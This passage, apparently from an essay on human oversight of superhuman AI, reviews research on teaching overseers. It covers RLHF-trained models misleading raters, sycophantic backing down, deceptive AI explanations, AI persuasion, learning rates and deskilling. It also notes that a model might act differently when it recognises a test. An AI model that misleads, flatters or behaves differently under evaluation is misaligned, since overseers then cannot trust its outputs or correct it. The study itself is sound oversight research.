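Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model that predicted human ratings was not given the stories. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer language model, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the misleading pattern disappeared. They reran only one version of the experiment, without human evaluators, and they accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead. Given the problems they found, the 2024 figures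 are a poor guide to the size of the effect in ordinary training.

The flawed set-up partly resembles rating a lesson about machine-unique knowledge, where the rater can't look up the answer either and may have to reward whatever sounds right. But a superhuman model would know the answer, while the model in the experiment usually had no way to work it out.

There is also evidence from real products. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after the model became excessively flattering. It also cites research in which people's ratings systematically favoured agreeable answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how such a bias in the ratings can carry over into the trained model's behaviour.

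Flattery also makes it harder to test a lesson by arguing with the teacher. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models trained on approval treat a challenge as a sign that their first answer was wrong. A model may therefore back down when it was right, and an observer can't tell this from a real correction. If the doctor objects to the rule about blood thinners and the model concedes, the doctor can't tell from the concession whether the rule was wrong.

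### What explanations do to agreement

Even an honest explanation can make errors harder to catch. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions, each with an AI's answer. Some answers came with an explanation, links to sources, or both. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI.

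| What people saw | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, and made people more confident and much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Sources raised agreement with right answers but lowered it with wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. For example, the AI answered that Brazil has over two thirds of South America's people, then gave figures showing it has about half.

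Deliberately false explanations can be more persuasive than honest ones. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing*, found this in an experiment with 1,192 people who judged headlines and trivia. Explanations were less convincing when their reasons did not support their conclusions, so some knowledge of logic may help. But logic won't expose a false premise. One of the paper's examples labels an explanation that a plane's black box is matte black as honest, and an explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange, so either someone swapped the labels or the researchers believed the wrong explanation.

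The effect of an explanation depends on what it lets people check. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue, as summarised in *Don't Be Fooled*, that explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make the advice easier to verify. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports consistent results from people checking facts in AI-written text. On the 280 sentences where an AI fact-checker was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while people working without it were right 71.3% of the time. Showing people the AI's search results and quotations improved their accuracy, but adding its verdict, reasoning and confidence made them rely on it too much. After people had improved with practice, even the search results and quotations stopped helping.

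Leaving out the answer may also help people learn. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) found signs of learning when people saw an AI's explanation alone, but not when they also saw its recommendation. So the doctors could read the evidence for each practice patient and decide before they see the model's recommendation.

### A lesson that raises agreement but not accuracy

Suppose the hospital tests its doctors on 100 past patients for whom it knows whether stopping the drug was right. These are hard cases, and the model is right about only 50 of them. The doctors take the test before and after the lesson, both times without seeing the model's advice.

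| | Same as the model when it was right | Same as the model when it was wrong | Total agreement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 50 | 30 + 30 = 60 |
| After the lesson | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 70 | 40 + 20 = 60 |

When the model is wrong, a doctor can be correct only by disagreeing with it. The lesson led the doctors to make ten more correct decisions where the model was right and ten more mistakes where it was wrong. If the hospital had used the model's advice as the answer key, the doctors would appear to have improved by 20 points, but they had actually learned to decide more like the model, including when it is wrong.

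The problem is easier to miss when the model is usually right. Suppose it is right about 90 of the 100 patients, and the lesson changes agreement at the same rates, from 60% to 80% where the model is right and from 40% to 60% where it is wrong. Correct decisions rise from 54 + 6 = 60 to 72 + 4 = 76, which looks like a large improvement. But the doctors now avoid four of the model's ten mistakes, down from six. That could be worthwhile if they were treating patients on their own, but not if their job is to catch the model's mistakes.

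Something similar happened with the yes-or-no questions. Among the answers without sources, half of which were right, explanations raised people's overall accuracy from 44.5% to 47.7%, but their accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong fell from 21.8% to 17.2%.

### Why persuasion is not teaching

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, had a text conversation with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The AI still shifted opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. Most of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI with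 a tool that also showed them what it would have written in their place, but they did not improve significantly.

The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to the debaters' typing speed and message length. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation with the limit and about 37 without it. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far people's opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. People were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate, and inaccurate claims were linked to a feeling of having learned a lot as strongly as accurate ones were. A hospital therefore can't judge a lesson by asking the doctors how much they learned.

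The AI's effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later.

A teacher has to improve how someone handles new questions, whereas a persuader only has to change their mind about the one under discussion. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry et al., 2025) measured both effects. Over a month, 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake, then discussed them with an AI that tried to persuade anyone who had answered wrongly. The conversations raised accuracy on those items by 21%, but by the fourth week, people's unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower than at the start.

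The AI mostly argued for the truth, because the researchers had first removed the items it misjudged. Each test of unaided skill used only four new items, and the researchers compared people's scores with their own earlier ones, so boredom could explain some of the decline. The experiment still gives no sign that a month of persuasive conversations taught people to spot fake news.

A convincing lesson doesn't show that the teacher knows much. Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* reports on an earlier study with nearly 77,000 participants, which found that very small models can learn to persuade as well as huge ones. Shorter lessons may be easier to check. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026), Li and colleagues found that a less wordy chatbot helped learners detect logical errors.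 A chatbot that always expressed uncertainty led people to accept fewer wrong answers, but had mixed effects on their learning.

### Safeguards and their gaps

The most important safeguard is still to score the doctors against outside answers, such as records of which patients later bled. This would expose the lesson in the worked example, but it could miss a mistake that the records share with the model's training data. For instance, if hospitals often failed to record bleeding that patients treated at home, both the model and the records would underestimate the risk.

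The hospital should also include patients about whom the model is known to be wrong, and report the doctors' scores on them separately, because a single average would hide any difference between these patients and the rest. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing an AI's two leading answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had got right. On questions it had got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

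The lesson can also include the model's known mistakes. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) found in experiments with 225 people that describing how an AI performs on particular kinds of cases helped them identify its failures. The doctors could learn, for example, that the model overestimates the risk of bleeding after an infection. But someone has to discover a mistake before anyone can teach it, and the undiscovered ones may be quite different.

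A separately trained model can then criticise the lesson before any doctor sees it. How much this helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose the teacher makes a hundred claims, ten of them false, and the critic misses one false claim in five on average. If the critic's misses are unrelated to the teacher's mistakes, about two false claims will get through. If the critic learned the same falsehoods from the same medical papers, all ten could. The hospital should therefore choose a critic with different training data where it can, and measure how often the two models make the same mistakes on questions with known answers. The doctors must also be able to judge the criticisms, which is also the difficulty with debate.

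Finally, the doctors can use what they have learned to predict the model's advice on new patients. The most useful cases are those where two possible reasons for the advice lead to different predictions, such as the young patient with low platelets. If the doctors predict badly, either they have misunderstood the lesson or it does not describe what the model does. Even if they predict well, they may have absorbed the model's mistakes, so they still need the test with outside answers. A model that can recognise a test might behave differently in ordinary use, so some of the predictions should be about routine work.

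None of this is enough when no outside answer exists. If nobody will learn the truth for years, the hospital can't grade the doctors' decisions or collect the model's known mistakes. It can still use critics and test predictions, but a group of models could agree with each other, and behave just as the lesson predicts, while all being wrong. To get a rough idea of how far to trust the teacher, the hospital could have the same model teach topics on which researchers have reliable answers that were not in its training data, and count how often those lessons mislead. This can't show that the lesson about blood thinners is true, and the model may be less reliable on questions that nobody else has been able to answer.

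### Trying the idea without the teacher

One reply to these worries is that a learner who can apply a concept to the world no longer depends entirely on the teacher. A grandmaster who learns a plan from AlphaZero can try it against strong opponents and reject it if it keeps losing. A laboratory can test the fragment-length signal for Alzheimer's on new blood samples. An overseer who has only accepted a model's verdict can't test it in these ways. This is a good reason to teach concepts in a form that people can use themselves, with clear predictions about what would happen if the concept were wrong.

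The check covers only what the learner tries. Someone can get good results for bad reasons, as did the people who learned architectural styles from wrong explanations. A concept may also work on common cases but fail on the rare ones that an overseer most needs to catch. Results can also take a long time to appear, as when a doctor stops a blood thinner.

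## How fast people can take in new knowledge

Even with an honest teacher and a correct rule, a doctor needs time to learn, and how much depends on several limits. A person can hold only a few things in mind at once. Each part of a skill takes practice, and a doctor who lacks the groundwork needs more of it. Some knowledge can be reduced to a short rule, while some is only a long list. People also forget. A clearer explanation won't replace practice, and neither will keep doctors from forgetting the lesson by next year, so a hospital has to find out which limit is holding its doctors back.

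### Bits per second

Hoffman's yield measured how fast an interviewer gets knowledge out of an expert. In 1986, Thomas Landauer, a researcher at Bell Communications Research, estimated how fast people take in and retain information, measured in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes Landauer's method.

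Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or heard words, music and nonsense syllables, then took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were true-or-false or multiple-choice, so even a vague memory would count. Often a second group took the same test without studying, which showed how many answers people could guess. Landauer divided the information people retained by the time they spent studying, and got about two bits per second for every kind of material.

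At that rate, a person would store somewhat over a billion bits in a lifetime, or a few hundred megabytes. Merkle thinks the estimate is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten. It also leaves out physical skills such as riding a bicycle.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) measures how fast people use information, whether or not they remember it later. A skilled typist produces about 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Other activities give similar figures: about 13 for listening to spoken English, 10 for a professional player of the computer game StarCraft, and 7 for an expert at Tetris. The senses, by comparison, take in about a billion bits per second.

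Ten bits per second is a rough average. Zheng and Meister's list includes 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. The figure also counts only information that changes the result of a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this includes which key a person presses but not how hard they press it. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. A paediatrician who senses at a glance that a child is seriously ill may therefore be using more information than these tasks suggest.

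People can also keep very little in mind at once. Nelson Cowan put the limit at about four items in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), though an item can be large. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four, but when the pieces were arranged at random, the master did no better than the beginner. Masters seem to remember familiar groups of pieces, each of which counts as one item. A learner has no such groups for an idea found only in a model, so even an expert may have to start by remembering its parts one at a time.

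### Why bits don't convert into understanding

Dividing a document's size by ten bits per second does not give the time needed to learn it, as memorising a pack of cards shows. There are about 2²²⁶ ways to order 52 cards, so remembering one order takes 226 bits. In 2018 the world record holder in one memory contest studied a pack for 12.74 seconds and recalled it perfectly after a five-minute wait. That is about 18 bits per second, one of the fastest rates Zheng and Meister found for memorising anything, but knowing the order of those cards was of no use outside the contest.

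MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to children under 8 is 57 characters long. At one bit per character, it contains about a quarter as much information as the pack of cards. A doctor could type it in six seconds and, at Landauer's rate, memorize it in half a minute. But the doctor still wouldn't know that the rule exists because tetracycline can blacken children's teeth, and so wouldn't know when to break it.

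Bits measure how many possibilities a message rules out. Whether the Riemann hypothesis is true is a yes-or-no question, so the answer carries at most one bit. Mathematicians had that answer within a day of the proof's release, but twelve days later they were still trying to understand the reason for it.

Zheng and Meister give an example in which a lot of experience conveys very few bits. Researchers raised kittens in surroundings painted with vertical stripes, and the kittens' brains partly reorganised to suit those surroundings. If a kitten fully learned that lines now fall within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180, it gained log₂(180/40), or about two bits, of information. At Landauer's rate that should take a second, but the kitten needed long exposure.

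The amount of information in a text also depends on the reader. Typists slow down sharply on random characters because they can't predict what comes next. Similarly, an expert can guess many routine steps in a proof, while a student finds something new in every line. The same proof therefore contains more information for the student, who is also less able to use it.

### Practice, one component at a time

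*An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) measured how fast students learn, which is closer to what an overseer needs. It divided school and college subjects into "knowledge components", small pieces of skill that a student can practise separately. For instance, working out 2 × 8 − 30 takes multiplication and subtraction. To work out 30 − 2 × 8, a student must also know to multiply first, which may be a separate component.

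One study analysed 1.3 million answers from 6,946 people using teaching software for mathematics, science and languages. It counted one opportunity to learn a piece of knowledge each time a student tried a problem that required it and got feedback. The students had usually had a lecture or some reading first, but still got only about 65% of the problems right at the first attempt. A typical student needed about seven opportunities to reach 80% accuracy.

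The calculation uses log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance of a correct answer. Each opportunity adds about 0.1:

ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62

ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39

(1.39 − 0.62) / 0.1 ≈ 8

This is close to the published median across 27 datasets. Students' progress depended more on the number of attempts than on elapsed time, which was the better predictor in only one of the 20 datasets with usable dates.

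The number of opportunities students needed depended heavily on what they already knew. Those who began at about 55% correct needed about 13, and those who began at 75% needed about four. But their learning rates differed little. A fairly slow learner would need about eight opportunities, and a fairly fast one would need seven.

If this is right, a missing prerequisite mostly means a lower starting point. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* supports this with data from more than 612,000 student interactions in general chemistry courses at two-year colleges. Students with weaker mathematics knew less at the start of topics that used mathematics, but they improved at nearly the same rate as other students. This is encouraging for a doctor who has forgotten some statistics. It is less clearly true for someone who needs to learn an entirely new subject, because all these students had qualified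 for the course.

The claim that people learn at similar rates is more doubtful than the claim that they need a lot of practice. *Critique of Paper* objects that Koedinger and colleagues measure learning only after the lecture. A student who begins at 75% may have learned more from the lecture, and most people would call that student a fast learner.

Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, also found a statistical problem. The analysis fits one straight line to each student's attempts, even though some students tried a component a handful of times and others hundreds of times. When Lee and colleagues kept only the first ten attempts at each component, the estimated spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118%. The average rate also rose, from 0.088 to 0.126 log odds per attempt, perhaps because people learn fastest at the beginning.

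Data from music lessons in Chinese schools show the same slowing. In *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education*, pupils practising a particular pitch were right 65.6% of the time on the first attempt, 70.4% on the fifth and only 72.7% on the thirtieth.

Rates also differ from topic to topic. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali's *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”* confirmed, with data from more than 15,000 people, that students learn at similar rates, but the average gain per opportunity ranged from 0.16 to 0.48 log odds across its six geometry topics. At those rates, going from 65% to 80% would take between two and five attempts. Seven attempts is therefore only a reasonable guess for an ordinary school topic.

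An overseer will often need more practice than these students did, because being right 80% of the time may not be enough to catch a model's mistakes. Getting from 65% to 95% would take about 23 attempts if each adds 0.1 log odds, and more if progress slows. A rule with a dozen components would need a dozen sets of practice cases, unless one patient can give practice on several components at once.

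People also start from a lower base when the knowledge is new. The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas solved 25% of the puzzles beforehand and 47% in the final test, after only four puzzles per concept. At the students' rate, they would have needed about 25 puzzles per concept to reach 80%. But they learned about two and a half times as fast as the students, so ten would have been enough if they had kept up that pace. This estimate is rough because there were so few puzzles, but it suggests that the experiment stopped well before the players had learned all they could.

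### How far an AI tutor can speed this up

The figure of seven opportunities comes from students who were already being taught well. Paulo Carvalho, one of Koedinger's co-authors, notes in Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner* that the students were answering questions and getting immediate feedback, and people tend to do better this way than by passively reading. An AI tutor has less room to improve on this kind of teaching than on a lecture.

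In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) taught 194 Harvard physics students two lessons, one with an AI tutor and one in a class built around group problem-solving. The median gain was more than twice as large with the tutor, an advantage of between 0.73 and 1.3 standard deviations. The median student spent 49 minutes on the lesson with the tutor, compared with an hour in class. However, the students took the test straight after the lesson and weren't tested again. The instructors also gave the tutor worked solutions, whereas a model teaching knowledge that only it has would have to produce its own.

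Trials in schools have had smaller or mixed results. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) found a gain of about 0.3 standard deviations in Nigeria after six weeks of after-school sessions in which pupils used a chatbot with a teacher's guidance. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so the additional hours probably explain some of the gain.

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics. A tutor designed to give hints raised practice scores by 127%, but pupils who used it did about as well on an exam without AI as those who had practised with only their books and notes. Pupils who had practised with an ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse on the exam than the books-and-notes group, probably because they had let it solve the problems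 for them.

Few trials test people long after they have studied. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), André Barcaui had 120 undergraduates study a topic with or without ChatGPT and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. Those who had used ChatGPT scored 57.5% and the others 68.5%, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The ChatGPT group used a general chatbot however they liked, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of a well-designed tutor.

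A good tutor might halve the time it takes to learn something people already know how to teach. But the evidence for a speed-up that large comes from a test given on the same day as the lesson, and overseers need to remember what they learn for much longer.

### The fewest examples that will do

The time needed also depends on how far the knowledge can be compressed. *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1995) measures this by counting examples. The learner starts with a set of candidate concepts, each of which gives a yes or no for every possible case. The teacher picks some cases and gives the correct answers, and the learner rules out every candidate that gets one of them wrong. The teaching dimension of a concept is the smallest number of examples that leaves only that concept. For a whole set of candidates, it is the number required for the concept that needs the most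 examples.

Suppose the doctor knows that the model's advice depends only on the platelet count, and that it recommends stopping the blood thinner whenever the count is below a certain whole number. Two examples can identify the number:

*Count 82: stop the drug.*

*Count 83: keep taking it.*

The first example shows that the threshold is at least 83, and the second that it is at most 83. Two examples are enough whether there are a hundred possible thresholds or a million. If counts could take any value on a continuous line, two examples would only show that the threshold lies between them, but the teacher could choose them as close together as the doctor needed.

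At the other extreme is an arbitrary table of n yes-or-no entries, where no entry gives any clue to the others. If the teacher leaves out one entry, it could still be either yes or no, so the teaching dimension is n. A table with an entry for every combination of 20 blood results, each either high or normal, has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries. A doctor who spent one minute on each would need nearly nine years of eight-hour working days to learn the table.

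Most useful medical knowledge probably lies somewhere between these extremes. Suppose the rule is to stop the drug when three particular results out of the 20 are all high, and the doctor already knows that the rule has the form "stop when everything on a certain list is high". There are more than a million possible lists, but four examples are enough to identify the right one. First the teacher shows a patient in whom only those three results are high. The answer is to stop, even though the other 17 results are normal, so none of those 17 can be on the list. Then the teacher shows three more patients, each with every result high except a different one of the three. Each time the answer is to keep taking the drug, so the result that is normal must be on the list.

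The examples work this well only because the doctor already knows what kind of rule to look for. Someone who thought the rule could be any table would learn only four of its entries from the same four patients. Prerequisites therefore also matter because they narrow the set of candidate rules.

The definition also assumes a learner who never forgets an example or makes a mistake when ruling out candidates. Koedinger's students had often been told the rule in a lecture and still needed practice to apply it. The teaching dimension therefore counts only the examples needed to identify a concept, not the practice needed to apply it. Ai and Muggleton's harmful game rules show that a learner may be unable to use a concept even after identifying it.

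The measure could still help a hospital decide whether teaching doctors the model's pattern is worthwhile. If doctors can handle new patients after a few dozen well-chosen examples, the pattern is probably close to a short rule. If they do well only on the kinds of patient they have already studied, it may be closer to a lookup table. In that case, doctors would do better to look up the answer and spend their time learning to check it.

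### A budget for ten overseers

How quickly people forget varies widely. *How Much Do People Forget?* (Thalheimer, 2010) reviewed experiments in which people lost between 0% and 94% of what they had learned. Even when the test came between three days and a week after the lesson, losses ranged from 2% to 89%. The material, the amount of practice and the type of test can all affect how much people forget.

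A simple budget shows why forgetting matters so much. Suppose n overseers each learn r separate items a year, and each forgets a fraction f of what they know. If they start the year knowing S items between them, then by the end they know:

(1 − f)S + nr

A team's stock of knowledge, S, stops growing when the team forgets as much each year as it learns. If n people each learn r items a year and forget a fraction f of what they know, this happens when fS = nr, or S = nr/f. In a made-up example, ten people each learn 500 items a year and f = 0.25. The team learns 5,000 items in the first year, and its stock grows to 8,750 after two years, about 15,300 after five and about 18,900 after ten. It levels off at 10 × 500 / 0.25 = 20,000.

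The model's rate of discovery doesn't appear in the formula. If the model found 100,000 useful items a year, it would have found a million after ten years, and the team would know less than 2% of them. If it found them ten times faster, the team would know less than 0.2%.

Learning 500 items a year is ambitious, because each overseer would need 3,500 practice attempts, at seven per item. If an attempt takes five minutes, that is about 290 hours a year, which is possible alongside a job. If each attempt means judging a patient's record for half an hour, it is 1,750 hours, which is most of a working year.

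The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Calculation | Different items the team can know |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case, with no overlap | 10 × 500 / 0.25 | 20,000 |
| A tutor doubles the speed of learning | 10 × 1,000 / 0.25 | 40,000 |
| Half the study time goes on revision, and f falls to 0.1 | 10 × 250 / 0.1 | 25,000 |
| Two people must know each item | 20,000 / 2 | 10,000 |
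| Everyone must know every item | 20,000 / 10 | 2,000 |

Specialisation therefore increases what ten people can learn tenfold, from 2,000 items if they all learn the same things to 20,000 if they divide them up. Specialising may also help each person learn faster. If it raised their starting accuracy on a new item from 55% to 75%, the Koedinger figures imply that they would need about four practice attempts per item instead of 13. They could then learn three times as many items in the same practice time.

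But specialists are harder to replace, and if only one person knows how the model handles kidney patients, nobody else can check that person's judgement. Having two people learn each item would halve the amount the group could learn, but would probably be worth it for anything dangerous.

Compressing knowledge into rules could help more. If one rule covers 20 separate facts, 20,000 rules would cover 400,000 facts. Good rules take longer to learn than isolated facts, but even if each took three times as long, the team could learn about 6,700 rules, covering about 133,000 facts, in the time it would take to learn 20,000 isolated facts. This gain depends on whether anyone can rewrite a model's knowledge in a shorter form, which is impossible where no pattern exists, as with the arbitrary table.

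The formula is probably too pessimistic in two ways. It keeps r fixed, although people who know more of a subject often have a head start on the next topic. It also applies one forgetting rate to old and new knowledge, although knowledge used for many years can last for decades. Correcting either would raise the ceiling, but overseers' hours would still be limited.

### What the models are producing

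OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026 gives some idea of how much new material people would have to read. The company had given its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). At a guess of 20 hours to read each manuscript carefully, one specialist would need 14,440 hours, or about seven working years, to read them all. Ten specialists would need about nine months for this one release.

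Finding such results can be very cheap. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that the computing needed to find solutions to ten earlier problems would cost roughly $2,000 at the company's public prices, or about $200 each. Two hundred dollars might pay a specialist for a few hours of reading. The estimate leaves out the work people did with the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts.

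OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts for errors less than 24 hours after posting them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026).

In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), the mathematician Najib Idrissi writes that somebody still has to find the useful results, connect them, explain them and turn isolated observations into a theory. Idrissi uses AI a good deal in research but is unimpressed by how it explains mathematics. The models may spend several paragraphs on elementary details and mention the key point only in a passing phrase, so the reader has to do some of the condensing that the writer should have done. Idrissi also thinks that a hundred times more theorems would not automatically make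 a mathematician's life a hundred times better.

In experimental fields, learning may not be the main limit. A scientist can understand a hypothesis and still lack the money or laboratory time to test it, and faster teaching would not help with that.

Human knowledge exceeded what any one person could learn long before AI. Idrissi says that even five years ago, the daily list of new mathematics papers was far too long for one person to absorb. Mathematicians managed by each reading a small part of it and relying on colleagues for the rest, which worked because somebody, usually the author, understood each paper. When a model writes the paper, there may be nobody who understands it, and one of the overseers then has to use part of the year's 500 items to learn it.

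## Keeping overseers competent after training

An overseer can pass every test at the end of a course and then lose the skill, because the model does most of the work that would have kept the overseer in practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in factories and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not automate. The operator also has to take over when something goes wrong. The job then needs more skill than usual, but the operator has had little recent practice.

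In Bainbridge's example, an experienced operator moves a factory process from one level to another smoothly, with very few actions. An operator who is out of practice overshoots and corrects too far, so the process swings back and forth, and the operator can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault or from clumsy handling. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Similarly, the first doctors to supervise the blood-thinner model will have spent years making the decision themselves, but their successors may not have.

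Watching the machine doesn't replace the practice. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens. Managers sometimes make operators write down the readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Decades before anyone had to supervise a superhuman model, Bainbridge also pointed out that if a company installs a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, asking a human to judge the computer's decisions is "an impossible task".

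### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

The best-known evidence that AI causes deskilling, the loss of a skill people no longer practise because a machine does the work, comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use it to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced a program that marks suspicious growths on the screen. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before the introduction and in 22.4% (145 of 648) after it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Rogelberg (2025) reports in Fortune that the result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected over-reliance on the AI.

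Lack of practice is unlikely to be the main explanation. The program ran only on certain days, so the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it. Doctors with an average of 28 years' experience are also unlikely to forget how to find an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused, and felt less responsible, when the AI was off. They cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. If they are right, regular days without AI aren't enough to protect a skill, because these doctors had them and still found fewer adenomas.

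The AI may not have caused the drop. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without the program, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may pull the camera out faster, leaving less time to look. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, objects that the study has no data on this withdrawal time. She also thinks differences between the two groups of patients probably remain despite the statistical adjustments.

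The examinations done with the AI give another reason for doubt. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. But the Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they used AI, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced. Either the AI made them search less well even while they were using it, or something else, such as haste, lowered their detection rates both with and without it.

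The size of the harm is also unclear. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). The largest fall, 12.1 points, was at the centre that started with the highest rate, 39.7%, and unusually high rates tend to drop back anyway. The evidence is also mixed. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study "a reassuring signal" for AI-assisted colonoscopy. The Polish result is a good reason to measure what doctors can do without AI, but it is a poor estimate of how much skill they will lose.

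### Learning new tools with AI

Overseers have to keep learning after their initial training because the systems they supervise change. Randomised experiments have tested how AI assistance affects learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half could use an AI assistant, which would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Shen and Tamkin give the score difference as 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%.

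The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill an overseer needs to find out why AI-written code is wrong. People working without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone. Results within the AI group varied widely with how people used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
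| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more capable programmers may have asked better questions. Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, questions whether the experiment proves that AI makes people "slower and dumber", as some readers assumed. The experiment measured how much people learned about something new in about half an hour, so it can't show whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have.

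People can also fail to understand work that they have just submitted as their own. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 students built a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, while others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The agent group produced more accurate code in less time, but understood it far less. Everyone then had to extend their own code without the agent. The agent group did slightly better, but only because they had started from better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for this head start, the agent group did worse.

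People also forget some of what they learn this way sooner. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their code immediately afterwards, compared with 48% of those who had used it. By a later test, the share who could not recall any line had risen from 24% to 41% in the AI group, but was still 4% in the group without AI. The students without AI also spent about 24 minutes on the tasks, compared with 16 for the AI group, which may explain part of the difference.

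### How long a skill lasts without use

No single practice interval suits every skill, because the rate of forgetting varies widely, as Thalheimer's review found. The mine-detector operators in Afghanistan needed a refresher course after only a month.

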